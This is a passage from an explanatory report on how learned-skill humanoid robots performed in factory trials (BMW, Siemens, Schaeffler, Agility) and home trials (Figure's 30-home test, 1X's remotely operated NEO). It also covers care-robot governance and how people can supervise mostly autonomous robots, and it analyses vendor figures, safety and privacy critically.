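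A robot also can't get an answer to a question if nobody is there. Patel and Chernova expect home robots to do laundry or tidy while their owners are away or busy, and a robot in an empty house can only act or wait. The threshold for acting is then 75 per cent again, and if the robot guesses wrong, nobody is there to put the bowl back before it makes another mistake.

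## What have trials in factories and warehouses shown?

Factories are easier than empty houses for robots with learned skills, because someone has already chosen the job, the parts arrive in roughly the same place each time, and a worker is usually near enough to help. In these conditions, humanoid robots (which have a roughly human torso, arms and hands, though several roll on wheels) have repeated a single task for weeks or months. But the companies behind the best-documented trials have not published how often people had to step in, so it is hard to tell how much work the robots saved.

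Almost all the figures come from companies that built or tested the robots. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) give results from a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The British robot maker Humanoid (2026) and Siemens (2026) describe a trial at an electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, where a robot moved plastic containers called totes. Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026) covers BMW's plant in Leipzig, where Hexagon's wheeled robot AEON is still learning its jobs.

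| | Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | AEON, BMW Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Placing sheet-metal parts for welding | Carrying totes from a stack to a conveyor | Several production tasks, while still in training |
| Duration | Ten or eleven months | Two weeks on site | Since December 2025, in stages |
| Output | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | 60 totes an hour | Not published |
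| Success rate | Not published (target above 99%) | Above 90% | Not published |
| Human interventions | Not published (target zero per shift) | Not published | Not published |
| Separation from workers | Extra barriers and partitions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source of the figures | Figure AI, BMW Group | Humanoid, Siemens | Hexagon Robotics |

### Three parts per car at Spartanburg

In a trial at a BMW plant, the humanoid robot Figure 02 took over a worker's job of picking sheet-metal parts from a rack and setting them on a fixture, where conventional robots weld them. It had about two seconds to place each part within five millimetres of the right spot. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) mentions two robots, and according to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026), one worked while the other charged.

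Both companies stress that the robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars, but this amounted to only three parts per car, or 90,000 in total. Ten months of ten-hour shifts, five days a week, would come to more than 2,000 hours, but the robots ran for about 1,250. That is equivalent to 125 full shifts, or 25 weeks, and Figure AI refers at one point to six months of daily running. Setup and testing presumably took up the rest of the period.

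Dividing the parts by the hours gives 72 parts an hour. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so it averaged 24 cycles an hour. Figure AI required 84 seconds per cycle, which would allow about 43 cycles an hour. Average output was therefore about 56 per cent of the required pace, so the 84-second requirement is not evidence that the robot kept up that pace all day. The robot was not necessarily slow, because it may have spent part of those hours waiting for the welding line. The percentage is also approximate, since both totals are rounded.

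Figure AI set two other targets. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, and it had to work with zero interventions per shift, which Figure AI defines as a person having to pause or reset the robot. The second target is much stricter. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle has about 430 cycles, so a robot that just reached 99 per cent would still misload the fixture about four times. It would have to detect and correct those mistakes itself to finish the shift without help.

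Figure AI has published neither result. It does mention "every intervention logged", so people evidently had to help at times, and those interventions were counted. BMW Group describes the robot's work as reliable and absolutely precise, which is hard to assess without the count. Figure AI has disclosed more about hardware, and says the forearm failed most often. Its engineers had packed motors, wiring and a circuit board into a small, hot space, and they redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, Figure 03.

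BMW also picked favourable conditions. It chose the body shop because automation there was already high and staff had long experience with new machines. BMW lists revised safety concepts, with additional barriers and partitions, among the lessons from the trial, and BMWBLOG describes barriers as a prerequisite for the work. The trial is decent evidence that a humanoid can do a repetitive job for months, but it provides very little evidence about how safely one would move among people.

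### What a 90 per cent success rate means for staffing

At Erlangen, Humanoid's HMND 01 robot took totes off a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down where workers would collect them. It repeated this until the stack was empty. The company reports 60 moves an hour with two sizes of tote, and success rates above 90 per cent.

At 60 attempts an hour, a 90 per cent success rate means six failures an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. Small improvements near the top of the scale matter a lot:

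| Success rate | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 24 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 0.5 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Both companies put the success rate "above" 90 per cent, so 48 failures a shift is close to the worst case. If the 60 moves an hour include only successful ones, the robot would have made up to 67 attempts an hour and failed up to 53 times in a shift.

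Whether 48 failures are tolerable depends on how long each one takes to fix. Suppose a worker can move a tote by hand in 20 seconds, so 480 totes would take her 160 minutes. If she needs two minutes to walk over, sort out a failure and restart the robot, the 48 failures take 96 minutes, and the robot frees only 64 minutes of her time. At a 99 per cent success rate, it would free about 150 minutes. A robot with a 90 per cent success rate saves labour as long as fixing a failure takes less than ten times as long as moving a tote by hand.

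Even this assumes that the worker can do something useful in the ten minutes between failures. If she has to wait for the next one, the robot saves nothing, so the savings depend heavily on how many robots one person can oversee.

Failures are also different from interventions. A robot that misses its grip may succeed on the second try without help, while a single jammed tote could stop it for an hour. A buyer would therefore learn more from the number and length of interventions than from the success rate. In an interview with Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, said the two measures his company cares about most are cycle time and human intervention. Hexagon has not published figures for either measure at Leipzig.

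Humanoid's announcement gives an overall success rate and a separate rate for autonomous moves, which suggests that some moves involved human help, but it doesn't give the number.

### Half an hour or eight hours?

The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) credits HMND 01 with more than eight hours of autonomous work, but its maker, Humanoid, reported in January "uptime exceeding 8 hours" and continuous autonomous work for only "more than 30 minutes". Uptime usually means that a machine was switched on and available, which doesn't rule out frequent human intervention. Siemens' April press release gave only the uptime figure, so a reader could easily take the eight hours for an unbroken autonomous run.

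The half-hour figure could describe HMND 01's best run or its usual one, and Humanoid doesn't specify which. At 60 moves an hour, half an hour is 30 totes in a row. A robot that fails at random one time in ten has only about a 4 per cent chance of moving any particular 30 totes without a failure, but an eight-hour shift gives it so many chances to start such a run that it would complete about two by luck. If the half hour was HMND 01's best run, the robot could therefore have been failing every ten minutes or so. If it usually kept going that long, its success rate must have been nearer 98 per cent, or it must have recovered from most failures without help. The factory's staffing needs would be very different in the two cases.

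### AEON at Leipzig and the plan for 1,000 robots

BMW first tried AEON at Leipzig in December 2025 and scheduled more tests from April 2026, before a pilot phase in the summer. In March, BMW planned to use two robots to assemble high-voltage batteries and manufacture components. On 12 June, Hexagon Robotics announced that AEON had begun some production tasks and was still training for others. The battery work had not yet moved from a development workshop to the factory floor. In October, Robert told Koetsier that one of AEON's current tasks was to pick up a spoiler at one line and carry it about a hundred feet to another. Hexagon promises deployment in production by the end of 2026.

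At BMW's presentation of the robot in Munich, Robert also said that AEON can learn to do a task by itself from roughly 20 demonstrations in which a person steers it remotely. BMWBLOG reports from the same event that BMW's robotics centre recorded about 2,000 demonstrations for a single task, picking parts out of a bin. The two figures may refer to jobs of different difficulty or to different standards of reliability. A BMW engineer said that automating the bin-picking conventionally would have taken far longer than the week they needed, so even 2,000 demonstrations may be worthwhile. Still, the hundredfold difference is a reason to doubt that such a robot can change jobs easily, which is the main argument for buying a humanoid. Koetsier pointed out in the interview, and Robert largely agreed, that ordinary automation is usually enough for a machine that will only do one thing in one place.

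Hexagon Robotics (2026) announced the plan for 1,000 robots in April with Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other moving parts, which intends to deploy at least that many AEON robots by 2032. The plan has little to do with BMW. Robert described a fleet spread over several factories, although the title of Koetsier's interview places all the robots in one. Schaeffler will also supply Hexagon with actuators, the motors that move the robot's joints, so it has a commercial interest in AEON's success beyond its own factories.

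The plan follows a 2025 pilot in which AEON loaded, unloaded and inspected parts at a group of machines. Hexagon calls the pilot successful but gives no output, error rate or count of interventions. Humanoid Guide's *Schaeffler trains Hexagon's AEON humanoid for factory work* describes the next stage, in which the two companies train and check the robot in a practice hall before it goes to work. The figure of 1,000 is a customer's intention for the next six years rather than a trial result, though it may be a sign of confidence.

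### Agility's cages

Agility, an American company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that fetches and carries bins. In March 2026, Agility claimed to have the only humanoid with more than three years of deployment in real industrial settings. If so, it has the longest record of any company discussed here, but Digit has worked in an enclosure, separated from people. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that every humanoid must for now operate inside a "work cell" with barriers about waist high. Rocking Robots' *Humanoids beyond the hype* adds that the safety system powers Digit down if a person enters.

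Johnson's reason was that AI can hallucinate, or produce a confident wrong answer, and that a machine so big and heavy must not act on one. Robert, in Munich, was more relaxed about this. He said his company sees very little hallucination because AEON's models learn from selected factory data instead of the open internet. He gave no error rate, and a model trained on selected data can still fail when an object or camera has moved slightly.

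The cage affects the economics as well as the safety, because a worker who goes in to pick up a fallen bin also shuts the robot down, so each failure takes longer to fix than it would in the open. The cage also limits what three years of operation can show about safety. Because the robot stops whenever somebody comes near, it has had almost no chance to hurt anyone or to show that it can avoid people.

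Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the company's newest robot, introduced in September 2026, as able to share a space with people "at a safe distance without relying on barriers", which the company calls cooperative safety. A robot that keeps its distance from workers can cross the same aisle, but it cannot necessarily hand somebody a part. The model is only weeks old, so there has been no time for a long trial among workers, and Digit's years behind barriers are a poor substitute for one.

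### Still slower than people

BMW followed its first Spartanburg trial with a harder job. Torka explains for the company in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 picks unsorted parts out of large containers, puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, and then pulls the loaded trolley. The parts may have shifted on the way to the plant, so the robot has to look, grasp and correct itself while moving its feet. A fixed program would struggle with this, so the job is a fair test of what learned movement adds.

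Reporters who saw Figure 03 in June 2026 found it slow. Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*, an account in a Mexican newspaper, compares its slow, stiff movements to those of a worker with a bad hangover. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice-president for logistics at the plant, conceded that the robots are "still slower than humans" but said they are improving fast. These are impressions from a visit rather than measurements, and BMW has published no times for robots or workers. But a company has little reason to understate its own project, so Wieland's admission probably deserves more weight than the favourable statements around it.

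A robot that moves at half a person's speed can still be worth having, because it could match that person's output by running for two shifts. But *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, from Automotive Logistics, reports that Figure 03 runs for four to five hours and then has to charge while a second robot takes over. The plant would therefore need two robots to match one person. The parts also have to be ready on time. BMW's assembly lines turn out a car about every 55 seconds, so if each car needs a part from the trolley, a robot that takes two minutes per part would soon hold up the line unless BMW added more robots or let them build up a stock in advance. BMW says the job could suit many plants but gives no target for the number of robots.

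BMW's representative told the audience in Munich that he could not see robots keeping pace in the near future on the assembly line itself, where people climb into moving cars to fit parts.

It is also unclear whether factories need robots shaped like people. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the *New York Times* that humanoids could be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). His point is that simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. AEON and HMND 01 have wheels, which Robert says use less energy and cover distance faster on a flat factory floor.

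The trials are tiny compared with ordinary automation. Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, nearly all of them doing work that engineers had programmed in advance. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robots over thirteen years, according to testimony from Agility's side to the US Senate Commerce Committee, while BMW's first trial used two. Schaeffler's full plan would give it about 1,000 AEON robots by 2032, or one for every 5,000 industrial robots at work in 2025. Sales of humanoids are also a poor guide to their use in factories, because most of those shipped so far have reportedly gone to laboratories and showrooms.

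### How much these robots decide for themselves

Companies describe nearly all these machines as autonomous, and to some degree they are, but none of them has much initiative. At Spartanburg, Figure 03 chooses how to grip a part that has slid into a corner, but people decided that the parts need sorting, in which order, and onto which trolley. Similarly, a person decides that a car door needs scanning and tells AEON, which finds the door, gets into position, takes the measurements and reports any defects, including ones nobody suspected. In Patel and Chernova's scheme, these robots are at or close to level 0, along with the welding arm.

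In Robert's idea of a fleet that moves between bottlenecks, the customer sends the robots where demand is highest. If software detected the bottleneck and sent them there without being asked, the fleet would have some initiative, but a wrong guess could leave another line without parts. None of the trial reports describes a test of this.

Figure 02 had a preset goal in the factory, so the results did not test whether a robot can judge what a person wants. It never had to decide, for example, whether somebody was still using a bowl before clearing it away. The preset goal also makes the robot easier to supervise, because a part held over the wrong slot is plainly a mistake.

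BMW's position on predictability is a little puzzling. Michael Nikolaides, who runs its production network, told BMWBLOG in March that the company avoids "black box models in live production". But Automotive Logistics reports that Figure 03 runs on Helix 02, a vision-language-action model, which most people would call a black box. Nikolaides may have meant that BMW tests each system thoroughly first, or he may not count a trial as live production. Either way, BMW can inspect the task and the area around the robot in advance, but it can hardly inspect the process that moves the arm.

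### What happened to injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The best independent evidence on how robots affect workers' safety is about an older kind of robot. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied injury records from Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019 and found about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries at sites with robots, but 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was before the robots arrived. A warehouse that would have had 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries without robots would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe with them, raising the total from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if there had been fewer than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. Many people would accept some extra sprains to avoid a crushed hand, but a company can make the same robots look protective by reporting only severe injuries, or harmful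 by reporting only non-severe ones.

Amazon's robots in those years were mostly low, wheeled machines that carried shelves to people, who stood at stations and picked out the goods. A plausible explanation for the split is that the machines took over much of the walking and hauling, while the people who remained repeated the same few movements faster. If so, many of the additional injuries happened without a robot touching anyone. In Vanguardia's report, Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, raises a related worry that companies could use humanoids to take over the interesting parts of the work and leave people with the dull parts.

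This is a warning for the newer trials, whose safety measures mostly concern collisions. A barrier that keeps Figure 03 away from a worker won't protect her wrists if a fleet of robots brings her parts faster than she can comfortably fit them. That danger is probably small for now because the robots are slower than the people around them, but it would grow if the robots became as fast as their makers hope.

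The study can't show how often humanoids would injure people. Amazon's machines were low and stable and followed set routes, whereas a two-legged robot can fall on someone, and a learned model can move the robot's arm in a way nobody planned. The records also end in 2019 and come from one company with its own work quotas, and the warehouses with robots may have differed from those without them in other ways. A comparable study of humanoids would need injury records from many sites over several years. BMW's first trial had two robots behind barriers, so it could not have produced enough injuries to compare, however dangerous the robots were.

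## What have trials in homes shown?

Robots with learned skills still fail at ordinary household chores about half the time. In a September 2026 test by Figure AI, whose humanoids worked at BMW, a robot finished 56 per cent of the chores it attempted in homes it had never entered. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, but plans to have its employees guide it through chores it doesn't know. Robots that help without being asked are even rarer. One that people can already buy, ElliQ, talks to its owner but doesn't handle objects.

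### Why homes are harder

At Spartanburg, the robot handled parts in the same few shapes and placed them on a stationary fixture. Homes vary, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Towels differ in size and material, beds differ in height, and some objects are half hidden under others. A robot in daily use would also have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

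Physical Intelligence, which developed the $\pi_0$ model, says that a home robot has to adapt at several levels. It must pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even from a pile of dirty dishes it has never seen. Even a robot that handles clothes perfectly must also know that they go in the hamper or the closet and not on the bed.

Cloth such as a duvet is hard to handle because it has no fixed shape or single right place to grip, and every pull changes it. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two humanoids that made a bed together and tidied the rest of the bedroom in under two minutes. Each robot had to infer from the other's movements what the other would do next. The company gives no success rate, so the video shows only that the robots succeeded at least once. Both robots ran the same network, which probably made each easier for the other to predict than a toddler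 or a dog would be.

A factory also has trained staff nearby. In a home, the nearest person may be a child, or someone who wants the robot because she can't make the bed herself. That person may not know whether an odd arm movement is normal, or how to restart the robot after a fault. Agility kept Digit behind a waist-high barrier, but a home robot can't be fenced off if it has to clear the breakfast table.

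### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its robot, its chief executive wrote in a post (Adcock, 2026). The robot ran Helix 2.5, a model that controls its whole body. It made 420 attempts, 140 at each of three chores, according to company counts reproduced in a post on a Korean programmers' forum (Park, 2026).

Figure collected no training data in these homes. It set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test, then had an AI model and a human reviewer check that none of them appeared in the recordings the robot had learned the chores from. The robot worked with the sofas, beds and table tops already in each home. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed.

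The company set the scoring rules in advance and used blind evaluation, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The robot got no credit for partly finishing a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | What counted as success | With human-behaviour data | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within a minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
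| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, within three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth, within a minute per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the version without the data, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3 per cent. The difference is too small to affect the result.

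The human-behaviour data come from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday work. Figure pays people to film themselves with a phone app while they cook, clean or stock shelves, according to its *Introducing Index*. At the time of that announcement, they were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, as much as 1,800 people filming around the clock would produce. Each of the three chores made up at most 1.90 per cent of Index, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports, so the robot did not simply learn from a huge stock of bed-making videos.

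Figure compared two versions of the model with the same architecture and the same recordings of the chores, but trained only one of them on Index first. The gap between 237 and 35 successes is far too large for chance and is good evidence that Index helped. But the version without Index began from random weights, whereas most vision-language-action models, including Figure's own earlier Helix 02, begin with a trained vision-language model. The comparison therefore shows that training on Index is much better than no earlier training, but not how much better it is than starting with a trained vision-language model.

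腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate to Helix 02 with half as much chore-specific data, even though Helix 02 had the advantage of learning from recordings made in the place where Figure tested it. If the result holds up, a company could sell a robot without first sending staff to record data in each buyer's home.

The headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model "generalises" at all. If Figure's results are right, that seems too strong for homes and objects, because the robot succeeded with ones it had not seen before. The criticism is fairer for chores, because the robot had learned all three elsewhere and Figure used a separately tuned version of the network for each. Success with an unfamiliar bed is therefore little reason to expect success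 with an unfamiliar dishwasher. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes Figure's own caution that it has not solved general-purpose humanoid robotics.

### What 56 per cent would mean for a household

A rule that gives no partial credit is hardest on chores with many steps. Suppose that the robot has the same chance $p$ of putting away each toy, and that one failure doesn't affect the next. With 14 toys, it clears the room with probability $p^{14}$. A 40 per cent success rate then means

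$$p = 0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94.$$

By the same reasoning, the robot handled each of the four towels correctly about 89 per cent of the time. Putting away toys had the worst result of the three chores, but the robot was probably better at putting away a single toy than at folding a single towel.

Without Index, the robot's chance of success with each toy works out at about 81 per cent. Raising that to 94 per cent made a completely tidy room eight times as likely. To clear the room 95 per cent of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.6 per cent of toys, which means failing with one in 270 rather than about one in 16. These figures are rough because real failures tend to cluster. For example, if a toy is wedged under the sofa, every attempt to reach it will fail.

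If the success rates stayed the same, a robot asked to do all three chores every day would finish them all on about one day in six. A household might not mind if the robot left one toy on the rug, since it would still have done most of the work, but Figure counts that trial as a failure. Figure counts a trial that a person had to stop for safety in the same way, though a household would take that much more seriously than a stray toy.

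Speed varied between chores. In Figure's video, the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Slow folding matters little if the owner is out, but then nobody is there to help if the robot gets stuck.

Figure expects more data to improve its robots. It trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, up to an eightfold increase, and their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. It could forecast the largest model's error very closely from the smaller models' results. This is encouraging for the company, but nobody yet knows how far prediction error has to fall before a robot finishes 95 beds out of 100.

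The rented homes also presumably had no family living in them during the trials. If so, Figure tested its robot with unfamiliar rooms and objects, but not with residents who might interfere with its work, such as a child who takes a toy back out of the basket. Gulf News adds that the results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

The research organisation Epoch AI says an outside assessment of robots on household tasks should cover how often the robot succeeds, how it fails, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and how well its skills transfer to new places and objects. Figure designed its test mainly to measure transfer. A buyer would also want to know about the rest, especially how the robot fails.

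Academic researchers have tested a much simpler machine in a real home. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) describes the machine, a wheeled telepresence robot that lets a remote carer look around and talk to the person at home. The carer chooses a destination and the robot finds its own way there, but the carer can take back control. The robot doesn't fold towels, so the trial can't confirm or contradict Figure's results. It does suggest that dividing the work clearly between person and robot is easier when the robot only has to drive across a room.

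### NEO and its remote operators

NEO is a humanoid that weighs about 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, it should be able to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. Owners give it tasks by voice or through an app. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. Owners also have to authorise this access, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*.

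Accounts of how much NEO does alone differ. 1X promises "basic autonomy", while Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that employees in the United States would carry out most tasks at launch. It also describes a hands-on test in which the *Wall Street Journal* found the robot slow and error-prone and saw it do nothing autonomously. The two descriptions are compatible if "basic autonomy" includes turning off a light but not loading a dishwasher. The *Journal* tested an early robot, and 1X has presumably improved the software since, but this is one of the few outside observations of NEO.

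1X's own wording adds to the uncertainty. denysvitali's *1X Announces NEO Home Robot with AI Learning Capabilities for 2026 Delivery* quotes the company as saying that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot's actions. That could mean watching NEO work and correcting it occasionally, or moving its arms throughout. In the second case, NEO has no autonomy during the session, and a person is in effect doing the housework remotely.

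In the latest reports, 1X was still planning its first deliveries to homes. *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, from heise, reports that the company has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and intends to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, the year it had announced for its first shipments. *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, from The Next Web, reports that robots from the factory first go to internal testing and the company's own home-testing programme. After Figure's September test, Market Business News found that 1X was still accepting pre-orders and giving 2026 as the start of US deliveries. Subscribers are to get their robots later, and buyers in other countries from 2027.

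### Why the operator has two jobs

Remote operation prevents failures in situations new to the robot and also produces training data, as Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* explains. If an operator steers NEO through unloading a particular dishwasher, 1X can train the next version of the model on the recording, and NEO may eventually do the job by itself. 1X would record these demonstrations in customers' kitchens, whereas BMW's robotics centre records its own in a workshop.

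The operator's two jobs, supervising the robot and producing training data, can conflict. An operator who is there only to supervise should step in as rarely as safety and good work allow. For training, 1X benefits most from many sessions in which the robot meets something it can't do. The arrangement isn't dishonest, since the owner gets her dishwasher unloaded either way, but a company that needs recordings has less reason to limit how often its operators step in inside people's homes.

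Booked sessions help with difficult chores, but they also leave the robot unsupervised for most of the day. If NEO drops a glass while fetching it at eleven at night, an operator who connects on Tuesday afternoons won't see it happen.

Continuous supervision would need many people. The Hayward factory is supposed to produce up to 10,000 robots in its first year. If every owner booked one hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts each day, and more to cover breaks or if the bookings all fell in the early evening. Sacra expects operators to move from doing the work to handling only unusual cases, which would reduce the number. That depends on NEO learning quickly and on how many robots one person can follow at once.

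Figure uses Index to collect human data without steering a robot through each customer's home, but this still involves cameras in homes. Contributors film in their own homes and workplaces. Customers can also book a contributor to come and help with chores, in which case the person with the camera is at least visibly in the room.

### What the operator can see

During a session, the operator sees the home through NEO's cameras. Besides requiring the owner's permission, 1X lets the owner mark "no-go" zones for the robot, and NEO can blur the faces of people it meets.

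Blurring a face makes it harder for an operator to recognise a guest, but it leaves the rest of the picture visible. A bank letter on the table, a packet of antidepressants or the state of someone's bedroom can reveal as much as a face. The operator may have to see these things to do the work, since she can't put away a medicine bottle that the software has blurred. If NEO blurs the image before sending it, 1X never receives the face, but if the software blurs only the operator's screen, 1X could still hold the original.

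A room the robot is forbidden to enter stays private only if the camera can't see into it. A robot in the hall may have a clear view through an open bedroom door unless the software also hides that part of the image. The owner can close the door, but she has to remember to do so before every session.

Early buyers apparently must consent to remote training, which lets company experts see through the robot's cameras, according to Particle.news' *1x opens preorders for neo a consumer humanoid home robot*. This is a news summary, so a buyer should check the contract, especially whether she can let an operator help but forbid 1X to keep the recording. If she can't, she could still avoid booking sessions, but her $20,000 robot would then be limited to tasks like opening doors, fetching things and turning off lights.

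Her consent doesn't cover everyone else in the house, such as a visiting friend, a babysitter or a teenage son. According to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X eventually hopes to help elderly parents and people with disabilities. These users may need the robot most, and so be least able to turn off the camera. Someone who can't get dressed without help has little choice if the only help available comes with a remote operator.

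### Care robots and remote monitoring

Research on home care is a useful check on the companies' plans because its researchers have dealt for longer with people who depend on the machine. Ragusa and colleagues reviewed 93 systems from papers published between 2018 and April 2026. Most monitor patients remotely, for example by tracking signs of heart failure and alerting a nurse. Only 16 have a physical robot.

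The reviewers graded each system by how much it can do without a person. They also recorded whether its paper described any governance, meaning human oversight, a way to override the system, a log for later checking or safety limits. They didn't count data protection alone as governance.

| What the system does | Systems | Of these, robots | No governance found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
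| Only senses, predicts or passes on data | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Analyses, alerts or recommends, and people act | 67 | 6 | 20 |
| Prepares or starts an action under human authorisation or supervision | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Acts without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 93 | 16 | 24 |

Eight systems, or about 9 per cent, act without waiting for someone to confirm, and three of them are robots. Robots were much more likely than other systems to fall into one of the two most active groups (9 of 16, against 13 of 77). This is to be expected, since people usually build robots to carry out actions.

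The other 69 systems have at least some governance, but a person doesn't necessarily watch each of them, because a safety limit or a log would also count. Ragusa and colleagues warn that the 24 systems with no governance described may still have safeguards. A research paper about a new sensor, for example, may not mention the off-switch. Even so, a hospital that wanted to use one of these systems could not tell from the paper who can stop it.

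Only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained use in the real world. All four leave the action to people, and none is a robot. Of the eight systems that act without confirmation, two had been through a pilot or a test with real users, and neither was a robot. The three robots among the eight had got no further than a design or a laboratory. The reviewers cautiously offer one plausible explanation, that systems are easier to put into use when a person makes the final decision.

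The review covers robots only where they form part of a larger monitoring or care system, so its figures don't describe consumer robots such as NEO. Two of the three reviewers disclose ties to a company, CoAImed.

### Which home robots act without being asked

ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that is already on sale, starts conversations itself and adapts its reminders and suggestions to its owner's routines, according to Ragusa and colleagues. It might suggest a walk or a glass of water. Some users find this intrusive, though a badly timed remark usually does no worse than annoy them. Its makers keep it away from medical decisions, and it isn't meant to diagnose anyone or to respond when someone's health gets worse.

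According to 1X, NEO works from spoken requests, a list of chores and booked sessions. If it turns off the lights every night because its owner once told it to, it is following a standing instruction, as a robot vacuum cleaner follows its timetable. Figure's robot didn't act on its own initiative in the 30 homes either, because the company chose the chore for every trial.

A robot that did physical chores unasked would have to judge the need correctly and then do the work. With the simulated user who reacts, GAP judged needs correctly 62 per cent of the time at best. If a robot matched that and then finished 56 per cent of the chores, only about a third of its unasked efforts would succeed. This is not a forecast, because the two figures come from very different tests.

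## Can people supervise robots that mostly run themselves?

People can supervise a robot fairly well if it detects its own problems, asks for help and can wait safely until someone comes. They are much worse at watching a machine that seldom fails and catching a bad movement in time. In one experiment with simulated drones, operators who missed a problem at first took more than four minutes on average to notice it. A robot that does chores unasked is even harder to supervise, because the person may not know it has started.

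### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve a robot's actions beforehand, watch it and step in, or review a record of what it did.

| | Approving each action | Watching and stepping in | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must see | The proposed action and the robot's surroundings | The robot and its surroundings, the whole time | A full record of what the robot sensed and did |
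| What she must understand | What the action will lead to | What the robot is about to do, and whether that is normal | What went wrong, and whether it could happen again |
| What she must be able to do | Refuse, or propose something else | Stop the robot or take over | Repair the damage and change how the robot works |
| How long she has | As long as the robot can wait | Often a second or two | Hours or days, but the action is over |

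A robot does too many things for a person to approve them all. In the two-layer systems that Hu and colleagues studied, a planner that runs on a timer sets a new subgoal every four to eight seconds. A person approving each one would make 450 to 900 decisions an hour and would probably soon stop looking at what she approved. She could approve whole chores instead, but she wouldn't know from "clear the table" whether the robot would take a glass she was still drinking from. Approval is most useful for a few actions that are risky and easy to recognise in advance, such as turning on the stove.

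Letting a robot act unless its supervisor objects in time would save her a lot of approval taps, but it treats silence as agreement, and she may be silent because she is on the phone.

A supervisor has the least time to intervene when she oversees a robot by watching it. If a gripper is half a metre from a child's hand and moving towards it at half a metre a second, she has one second to notice, decide and press the stop button, so in practice she has to predict the movement before it starts.

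A review after the fact can't prevent a broken glass, but it can uncover a pattern that a watcher would miss, such as a robot that clears the bowls a few minutes too early every Sunday. The review is only as good as the record. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), whose *EmbodiedGovBench* tests how well people can control robots, want the record to include who requested an action, who carried it out, which rule the system checked and whether a person stepped in.

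### Why automation leaves people the hard part

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise automation. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She then has to check that the machine is working properly and take over when it isn't, and automation makes her worse at both.

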